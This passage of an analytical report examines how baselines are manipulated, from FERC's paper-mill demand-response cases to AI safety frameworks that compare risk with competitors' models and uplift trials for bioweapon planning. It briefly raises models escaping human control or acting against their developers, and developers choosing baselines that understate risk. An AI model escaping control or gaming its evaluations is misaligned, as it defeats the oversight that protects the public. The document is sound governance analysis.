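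*Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that the study blamed weak environmental oversight. Schneider and Kollmuss's institute recommended international supervision for all Joint Implementation projects. According to SEI's *Joint Implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, companies in the European Union's emissions market used almost two-thirds of the scheme's credits. Excess credits from Russia could therefore raise emissions in Europe.

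### Five days at two paper mills

Grid operators sometimes pay large customers to use less electricity when demand is high, a practice called demand response. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, had a programme that paid customers for the difference between their baseline and the power they took from the grid. It applied on working days from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m.

The operator set a new customer's baseline at its average consumption, hour by hour, over the first five business days. It then updated the baseline daily, excluding days when it had accepted the customer's offer to use less power. The exclusion prevented genuine cuts from lowering a customer's later baseline (the ratchet effect), but it also allowed a customer to keep its first baseline indefinitely by having an offer accepted every day. The lowest permitted offer was $50 per megawatt-hour, usually below the market price, so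 the operator almost always accepted offers at that level.

Rumford Paper's mill in Maine used about 95 megawatts and normally generated almost all of it on site. In 2007 Richard Silkman, who managed the consultancy Competitive Energy Services (CES), devised a plan for the mill to join the programme. The mill would turn down its generator during the five days of measurement and buy the missing power from the grid. It would use no more electricity than usual, but its baseline would rise because the programme counted only power from the grid.

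The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, describes what happened next in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against CES. A second order of the same title, issued the same day, describes the same manoeuvre on a smaller scale at Lincoln Paper and Tissue, another mill in Maine.

| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the mill's own generation | 30–40 MW | 3 MW |
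| Power from the grid during measured hours | 30–45 MW | about 19 MW |
| Power from the grid after 6 p.m. on those days | 5–10 MW | about 16 MW |
| Cost of the extra purchases | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Programme payment for the first day | $36,193 | $5,015 |
| Total programme payments, including intermediaries' shares | $3.34 million | $0.45 million |

After the five days, both mills ran their generators as usual and offered reductions on almost every working day until early February 2008. The operator paid them because their normal purchases were below the inflated baselines. Silkman had told Rumford it could recover the $120,000 within a week. Rumford kept 85 percent of the payments, or about $30,800 on the first day, and at that rate it would recover the money in four days.

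### When inflating the baseline pays

The calculation is the same for a large mill and a small one. Suppose each extra megawatt-hour costs *c* during the measurement, which lasts *W* days. Afterwards, each megawatt-hour of apparent reduction earns *p*, and the baseline stays in place for *N* days. If the programme covers the same hours each day, inflating the baseline pays when:

N × p > W × c

Rumford's extra electricity cost roughly $60 per megawatt-hour, before any saving on fuel. At the minimum payment of $50 per megawatt-hour, the cost of inflating a baseline for five days is recovered after six days of payments. Rumford's baseline stayed almost unchanged for more than six months, and the programme paid out about 28 times what it had cost to inflate it.

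A programme operator can make manipulation less profitable by measuring for longer. With a 60-day measurement and the same prices, the customer would need 72 days of payments to break even. But a longer measurement makes the baseline less accurate for honest customers whose business has changed since the measurement began. Alternatively, the operator could wait until the days have passed before choosing which ones count. To inflate its baseline, a customer would then have to buy unnecessary electricity on many days that might not count.

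ISO New England instead shortened the time a baseline could stay frozen. In February 2008 it raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour and tied it to fuel prices. It could then reject offers on more days, and a customer's ordinary consumption on those days would lower its baseline. This made inflating a first baseline less valuable but did not prevent it. The operator had told FERC that redesigning the baseline formula could take several months to more than a year.

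### What the companies argued

Neither mill denied turning down its generator during the measurement. They disputed that this was fraud.

CES argued that no rule prohibited what Rumford did, and that the mill had no "normal" baseline because its trade with the grid fluctuated from hour to hour. It also blamed the programme's low minimum offer for keeping baselines frozen. FERC replied that a customer only had to operate as it routinely would, and that companies can commit fraud without breaking a specific rule. A flaw in a programme may make manipulation easier but does not excuse it. FERC also found that buying expensive grid power only during the measured hours served no legitimate purpose.

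Lincoln argued in its defence that its generator was already saving the grid electricity, and that the programme should reward this "pre-existing" demand response. On this view, turning off the generator showed the operator how much power the mill would need without it. That would also explain why Lincoln turned it off only while the operator was measuring. But the argument would entitle the mill to payment for running a generator it was going to run anyway. FERC rejected the argument because the programme paid customers to reduce their consumption from the grid, and Lincoln had not done so.

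CES and Lincoln also said that the operator and Constellation, which enrolled both mills in the programme, had their meter data and did not object. According to FERC, however, CES and Rumford never told the operator that Rumford had turned down its generator. When the generator failed in November 2007, the operator, which didn't know how the mill had produced the July baseline, advised CES to restore it.

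### Meter readings and sworn testimony

The pattern of meter readings was suspicious. Electricity purchases rose shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five measurement days, fell at 6 p.m., and returned to their usual level when the measurement ended. A broken generator or a large order could explain higher purchases, but probably not changes that matched the programme's timetable.

By January 2008 ISO New England had told participants that several customers had learned to profit from inflated baselines. Its market monitors referred the matter to FERC, which opened an investigation. FERC could demand records and sworn testimony, and its staff took nine depositions, according to Bangor Daily News' *FERC claims Lincoln Paper manipulated energy market, seeks $4.4M in penalties* (2012). The agency obtained an email from Silkman to Rumford, sent five days before the measurement began, that discussed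 the $120,000 cost and how quickly the mill could recover it. A Lincoln witness testified that the mill probably would not have turned down its generator if it had not been joining the programme.

Schneider's evidence on HFC-23 also comes from comparing the same plants at different times. It shows their behaviour changed with the credits, but he had no internal emails or sworn testimony to show what the managers intended.

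### Findings, settlements and penalties

FERC found that Lincoln, CES and Silkman had each violated its rule against market manipulation. FERC both investigated and decided these cases, so its findings are not equivalent to a court's judgment. Rumford settled before FERC reached a finding against it. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the company admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. According to the agreement, Rumford's senior managers had repeatedly asked CES whether the plan was legitimate, and CES and Silkman assured them it was.

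Lincoln did not pay, so FERC took it to federal court. The court refused to dismiss the case, and Lincoln later settled. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records that Lincoln, too, admitted the facts and neither admitted nor denied fraud. The inflation of both baselines is therefore well established, but no court decided whether it was fraudulent.

| Party | Penalty | What happened |
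|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $10 million, agreed in 2013 | FERC accepted $3.04 million in total, including $2.84 million of returned payments, because the company was bankrupt |
| Lincoln | $5 million, assessed in 2013 | The company settled in 2016 while in liquidation, and was unlikely to pay in full |
| CES | $7.5 million, assessed in 2013 | It settled in 2020 for a penalty of $708,159 and the return of $166,841 |
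| Silkman | $1.25 million, assessed in 2013 | He settled in 2020 for $600,000 |

FERC penalised Silkman personally, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020) reports that he and CES would pay a combined $1,475,000 over seven years under a settlement. They settled more than 13 years after Silkman had proposed the plan to Rumford. The two penalties came to almost eight times what CES had earned from the scheme.

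The mills' bankruptcies weakened the deterrent. Rumford gained about $2.7 million after the cost of the extra electricity, but apart from returning the programme's payments, it paid only $200,000. If a company expected to pay what Rumford paid, and ignored legal costs, the scheme would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above roughly 90 percent. If it expected to pay the full amount in the agreement, the scheme would become unprofitable at a chance of about 21 percent.

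FERC's list of enforcement actions also includes a 2013 settlement with Enerwise Global Technologies over the fraudulent inflation of a demand response baseline in another regional market. Enerwise returned $20,726 and paid a $780,000 penalty. In 2023 Big River Steel agreed to return $15.9 million from a demand response programme and pay a $6 million penalty, without admitting or denying a violation. FERC does not say in its summary that the company inflated its baseline.

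In April 2026, FERC ruled on a much larger case, which concerned energy efficiency instead of demand response. It found that American Efficient had manipulated two regional markets by collecting payments for a project that did not reduce energy use, and ordered the company and its affiliates to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty. American Efficient could claim savings it had not caused without inflating its past consumption, so comparing meter readings from before and after a measurement window might not have exposed the problem.

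## AI safety frameworks that measure risk against other models

The paper mills had to buy extra electricity to raise their baselines, but when an AI developer compares its new model with those already on the market, its competitors can raise the baseline for it. When another company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, the existing risk goes up and the next model's contribution looks smaller. Several developers have written such comparisons into their safety frameworks, and some have reserved the right to weaken their own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

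### The baselines a developer can choose

A developer that wants to measure how much its new model would help an amateur attack a computer network must choose a baseline. It can compare an amateur using the model with one who has no AI, only a search engine and textbooks. It can instead give the second amateur the technology of a fixed past date (such as the best models of 2023), the best models available today, or a particular competitor's model. Researchers who run trials of AI misuse face the same choice when they decide what the control group may use.

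In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga sort these options into two groups. A pre-AI baseline describes a world without modern AI systems, and they count a world with only 2023-level technology as an example. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Only a post-AI baseline rises when someone releases a more dangerous model.

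According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), it is often unclear whether a post-AI baseline includes the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Another open question in the paper is whether to count models that competitors are expected to release. If companies did so, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

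The baseline can affect two decisions. Developers first decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, and then whether their safeguards are good enough to release it or train it further, according to a 2025 report on risk thresholds by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the baseline is high in the first decision, the developer may never consider extra safeguards. In the second, a high baseline can justify weaker safeguards for a model that the developer already considers dangerous.

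### Five acceptable releases

Suppose that, on an invented scale, the risk of a serious attack is 10 without modern AI, and the public would tolerate a total of 30. Five companies release one model each, in turn. They all follow the rule that a model may add no more than 5 points to the existing risk.

| Company | Risk before release | Risk after release | Added to existing risk (post-AI baseline) | Total added since the start (pre-AI baseline) |
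|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 19 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 19 | 23 | 4 | 13 |
| D | 23 | 28 | 5 | 18 |
| E | 28 | 32 | 4 | 22 |

Every release passes the test, but the total exceeds 30 after the fifth. No company inflated its baseline or misreported its results, and company E can truthfully say that its model added less than B's or D's.

With a pre-AI baseline and a limit of 20 added points, E could not release its model. E alone would then be restricted, even though the other four companies had used up nearly all of the limit. The pre-AI baseline measures the total increase but doesn't determine which company should hold back.

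A company can also get around the limit on each release without making its model safer. If a model would add 9 points, the company can first release a weaker version that adds 4.5, then the full model a month later. Both releases pass if the baseline includes the company's own models.

Percentage limits also allow larger increases when the existing risk is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring increases in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If each company in the example could raise the existing risk by 20 percent, A could add 2 points and E could add 4.1, because the companies before E had already raised the risk.

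The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, calls this accumulation "risk creep". Risk creep reverses the ratchet effect, because each dangerous release makes the next test easier to pass instead of harder.

### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

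Three of these companies introduced or broadened such a provision within about six months. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in February 2025 and OpenAI did so in April.

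Anthropic reasoned that in such a situation its own contribution to the increase in risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and to press the US government to regulate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also committed to keeping its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's, but the clause that Williams and colleagues quote does not contain this condition.

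OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets stricter conditions. OpenAI can reduce its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a model with high or critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, and only if the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

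The requirement to remain more protective than the competitor sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests and the competitor's blocked 20 percent, OpenAI could drop to 25 percent and still meet it. Protection therefore depends mainly on the requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself assesses whether it has.

### The three judgements

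Williams and colleagues identify three judgements a company must make before using such a clause. None of the companies explains in its framework how it would make them.

The company has to judge whether the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers already find this hard with their own models. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them. In February 2026, it wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

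A company usually knows much less about a competitor's model than about its own. It may have to rely on press releases and research papers that use different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities. If it believes an exaggerated claim, its baseline will be too high. An AI developer may be able to support a generous baseline by citing a competitor's advertising, whereas forest developers had to find a heavily deforested area.

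The company also has to judge whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Competitors may keep some safeguards secret, and others may not be visible in how the model behaves. Two companies can achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, which makes a comparison with someone else's unreliable.

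Finally, the company has to judge whether weakening its own safeguards would leave the total risk roughly unchanged. It therefore has to decide what increase counts as "meaningful", the word OpenAI uses, or "small", the word Anthropic used.

Honest mistakes could be in either direction, but a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its competitors' models and underrate their safeguards, since both errors make its own contribution to risk look smaller. Cooperation between companies could reduce these errors. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Williams and colleagues suggest that exercises like this could support assessments of risk relative to other models.

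### When another dangerous model adds nothing

Even if a company gets the first two judgements right, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three: criminals must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and a competitor offers an equally capable model without safeguards. Thirty know about it and can run it. The other 70 know only of a popular chatbot, whose safeguards block their requests. If the chatbot's developer removes the safeguards, the most dangerous model available is no more capable than before, but 70 more people can get help. A developer that compares only the capabilities of the two models would conclude that it had added no risk.

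Williams and colleagues consider the conditions about knowledge and switching questionable. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but a model that people must install on their own computers can be much harder to use than a website. They think the remaining condition is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak. They cite a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how attackers can misuse combinations of individually safe models.

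The argument for matching a competitor is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice to one in a million users, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people. Loss of control is similar. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double the risk, and the two might also make each other more dangerous.

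### The frameworks in 2026

Developers revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each company's wording. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

| Company | Date of wording | What it compares a model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The best models of 2023 for one weapons threshold; competitors' models when it justifies going ahead | Whether a model crosses the threshold; whether to continue despite high industry-wide risk |
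| OpenAI | April 2025 | A competitor's dangerous model with weaker safeguards | How strong its own safeguards must be |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | How well it protects a model from theft |
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Current tools, including models anyone can download | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
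| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether a model crosses a threshold |

All six companies choose the comparison and judge the result themselves, so these are self-set baselines.

Anthropic changed its policy the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it described the policy as a public commitment to keep its models' risks below acceptable levels, and the clause about competitors was an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain how Anthropic reversed this approach in February 2026. It used to start with strict safeguards for future models, which it could lower if competitors did not follow. It now starts with more modest safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

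Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses different baselines for different purposes. A model crosses one threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best models of 2023. If the baseline included current models, a team that could already get the same help from another company's model would not need the specialist either, so the new model would seem to add nothing.

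Anthropic also promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, even when it thinks its own contribution is small. But it can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead. If it considers the risk across the industry high and relies partly on this argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Ordinarily the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but if the argument plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the policy, must approve the risk report.

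These rules make the argument easier to scrutinise, but Anthropic decides whether marginal risk played a major role or only a partial one. It must obtain an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information.

Anthropic's commitments that refer to competitors now mostly add to its obligations. If it has a significant lead with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their safety. It will also try to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. It makes no equivalent promise to delay if it has no lead and its competitors are careless, the situation the old clause covered. Anthropic no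 longer needs permission to lower those future safeguards, because it no longer promises them unconditionally.

OpenAI's clause was still part of the Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and wrote in it that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

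Google DeepMind's provision covers security against theft. The third edition of its framework was announced in September 2025, in a post updated in April 2026 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Under the second edition, the company might have lowered its security if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Under the third, the comparison is with publicly available models that have weaker security. A company can meet this condition without showing that those models have been harmless. Google DeepMind also writes that some measures have limited value unless the whole industry adopts them.

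Meta's test is the hardest to fail. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model is critical only if the catastrophe would not occur without it. If two companies had equally dangerous models, either could say that the catastrophe would occur without its model, and neither model would be critical. The first company to release such a model could fail the test while the second passed. This matters because Meta says it would stop developing a critical model whose risk it couldn't reduce, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). For models below the critical threshold, Meta weighs the risks against the benefits. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

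Microsoft and Amazon say less about competitors. Microsoft's baseline includes models that anyone can download. Amazon's "existing tools" might include other AI models, but its only example is internet search. Counting other models could keep a new model below Amazon's threshold, because the new model may be far more useful than a search engine but no more useful than its competitors.

### Whether companies have used these clauses

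No company appears to have announced lowering its safeguards under such a clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that no developer had yet paused for safety while others moved ahead without strong protections.

The lack of an announcement is better evidence about some companies than others. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so its silence suggests it has not made one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could apply their baselines in every ordinary assessment without lowering any existing safeguard. If one of them decided that a model was below a threshold because similar models already existed, it would have no change in safeguards to announce.

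Anthropic's most visible decisions in late 2026 were cautious. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company can therefore slow down before its competitors do, even if its framework doesn't require it to.

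According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Acting alone, Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, though Amodei said it might increase this over time.

### The case for marginal risk and the replies

Comparing a model with what already exists is often the right way to measure the risk its release would add. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, citing Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argues that this marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI increases an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. A developer shouldn't be held responsible for all cyberattacks, since criminals were attacking computers long before chatbots existed. The paper makes an exception for dangers that AI creates, such as a model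 acting against its developer's wishes.

A fixed baseline can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals begin selling an easy-to-use hacking kit, evaluators who compare a new model with a 2023 baseline could attribute some of the kit's effects to the model. Comparing the model with current tools would avoid this error. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk.

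Companies also make a more controversial argument based on competition. Safeguards cost money, and if a competitor offers an equally capable model without them, a careful company may lose customers while criminals use the other model. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped development, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that this collective action problem is real. They also think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to make promises it won't keep.

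They nevertheless warn about the incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. If it had kept the promise to pause and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy removes the pressure created by that promise, but Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify a release, so it benefits from a low estimate of that risk. This gives Anthropic an opportunity to inflate the baseline, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

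A more basic objection is that marginal risk can fall while the danger grows. Suppose each new model has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. The first model adds 20 percentage points of risk. The second makes a difference only if the first doesn't cause the catastrophe, so it adds 20 percent of the remaining 80, or 16 points. If each model's chance is p, a model that follows n others adds:

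marginal risk = p × (1 − p)ⁿ

The fifth model brings the total risk to 67 percent but adds only 8 points, although it is as dangerous as the first. With a 1 percent chance per model, the effect almost disappears, since the second model still adds 0.99 points. The calculation is therefore most misleading when the existing risk is high, which is also when Anthropic's rules on marginal risk apply.

Williams and colleagues make a similar point about responsibility with the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can say that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable anyway. An AI developer that recognised a risk and later removed its safeguards because a competitor had none might be in a similar position, especially since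 it could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Other industries also use relative baselines, but usually with a different comparison. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, so the standard rises as technology improves. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards towards those of its least careful competitor can lower the standard, and one company with weak safeguards could lead several others to weaken theirs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could instead commit to standards at least as strict as those currently in use, and share enough information for others to know what those standards are. This would prevent standards from falling only if "currently in use" meant something stricter than the weakest safeguards on the market.

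Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis also refers to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other companies' systems. In a market with a few large developers, some of those risks may be avoidable. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the dangers of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. A leading company that keeps its safeguards may make it harder for others to drop theirs, so it shouldn't treat their behaviour as fixed when it calculates its own contribution to the risk.

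Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about what drives the risk. They also recommend preparing to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer can follow the first two recommendations on its own but has much less control over the combined risk. In the five-release example, company E could keep the total at 28 by withholding its model, but only until a sixth company released a model that added 4 points and passed the same test.

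## Control groups in trials of AI misuse

A developer can run an experiment to measure how much its model adds, instead of estimating this from what it knows about competitors. In an *uplift trial*, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. Uplift is how much better the first group does than the control group, whose performance is the baseline. The developer compares uplift with a threshold to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. If the developer runs the trial itself, it chooses who is in the control group and what they can use.

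Suppose 40 percent of participants complete a task with a new model.

| What the control group can use | Success in control group | Success with new model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 20 points |
| Internet search and last year's model | 32% | 40% | 1.25 | 8 points |

With a threshold ratio of 1.5, the model needs stronger safeguards after the first trial but not after the second, although people using it did equally well in both. The first control group provides a pre-AI baseline and the second a post-AI baseline, and neither is necessarily wrong. The developer would inflate the baseline if it gave the control group more help than real attackers could get without its model.

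The choice of control group also affects how many people the trial needs. Researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 40 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. They need about 560 in each group to detect the difference between 32 and 40 percent. A small trial that uses last year's model as the control will therefore probably find no significant uplift even if there is some.

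### Choices that raise or lower uplift

Researchers make several other choices that affect the result, usually in the directions below.

| Choice | Tends to lower uplift | Tends to raise uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' knowledge of the subject | Experts who can do much of the task anyway | Novices who know enough to follow advice |
| Participants' experience with AI | None | Training or long practice |
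| Time allowed | Long enough for the control group to catch up | Short enough for faster progress to matter |
| Control group's tools | An older model, or search with AI summaries | Search without AI |
| Set-up of the tested model | Safeguards on, no extra tools | Safeguards off, extra tools |
| Task | Practical work in a laboratory | A written plan |
| Scoring | All or nothing on a very hard task | Credit for each completed step |

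Neither a ratio nor a difference in success rates always makes uplift look smaller. If a model raises success from 2 percent to 8 percent, the ratio is 4 but the difference is only 6 percentage points. If it raises success from 50 percent to 80 percent, the ratio is only 1.6 but the difference is 30 points. A developer that picked the measure after seeing the results could choose whichever made the uplift look smaller.

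*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that well-resourced groups may get less relative uplift because they are already capable. But a modest improvement could matter more in their hands, since they also have specialists and advanced laboratories. A low uplift ratio among experts is therefore less reassuring than the same ratio among novices. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

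The uplift a trial measures also depends on how much experience participants have with AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift in people who had never used AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. A trial held just before a model's release could therefore be accurate at the time but underestimate what the model will let people do a year later.

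### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. OpenAI had run one with GPT-4 in 2024, on 50 experts and 50 students. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's trial found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant.

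Anthropic's trial was much smaller, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside firms supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic published the results in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that accompanied the model's release. It also gives the thresholds, which Anthropic based on its own threat analysis. A ratio of at least 5, or a difference of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

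| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

No model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial. Because the control group scored 25 percent, even a score of 100 percent would have given a ratio of only 4 and a difference of 75 points. A model could have reached either part of the threshold only if the control group had scored 20 percent or less.

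The control group's score was also very uncertain because so few people took part. If the true score was 12 percent, the bottom of the stated margin, Opus 4's ratio would be about 5.3, above the upper threshold. If it was 38 percent, the ratio would be about 1.7, well below the lower threshold.

Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company decided that the ratio was too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and applied them. It also acknowledged that written plans are a weak substitute for real attacks, which require materials, practical skill and persistence. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors.

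A different control group would have made that decision harder to justify. Anthropic had run the trial earlier with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a ratio of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated marking scheme. If the control groups in the two rounds were comparable, people with Opus 4 did about 1.65 times as well as people with Sonnet 3.7. If Anthropic had given the control group Sonnet 3.7 and kept the same thresholds, Opus 4 would have passed easily.

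Anthropic ran another trial in 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using a version of the model that could carry out tasks itself. The ratio is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4, but the trials used different tasks, so the two models may not have been equally helpful. The summary also reports that people with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 for people with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

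### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in a real laboratory and found no evidence of uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that everyone did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks, including the participants who had only the internet. The model therefore had little room to improve the results, and Anthropic considered the pilot inconclusive. It then helped sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

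The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, funded a much larger trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 novices to work with AI and 76 to work with the internet alone. The researchers consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

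The researchers' main measure, announced in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant uplift, but it could not rule out that AI had more than doubled the success rate. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

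The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks proved too hard. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. About 75 people per group would have given them 90 percent statistical power, meaning a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large if it existed. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, they had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

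The AI group did better on less demanding measures. It had a higher success rate at four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was on one task, which 68.8 percent of the AI group completed, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059), but it became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended regularly (79.7 against 62.5 percent, p = 0.025). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, so a shorter trial might have found a larger gap.

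A developer who chose among these measures after the trial could report either no uplift or clear uplift. Hong and colleagues limited this choice by registering their main measure before the trial and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but they didn't yet know the groups, so they couldn't tell which one the change would help.

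Their pooled estimate, which they calculated after seeing the results, is that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). In another 2026 trial in the *Threshold Exceedance* comparison, 57 novices did computer-based tasks instead of laboratory work, and AI raised their accuracy by a factor of 4.16. The two trials used some of the same models. The contrast suggests that a ratio from a written or computer-based trial is a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory, though the participants and scoring also differed.

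### When no significant uplift counts as safe

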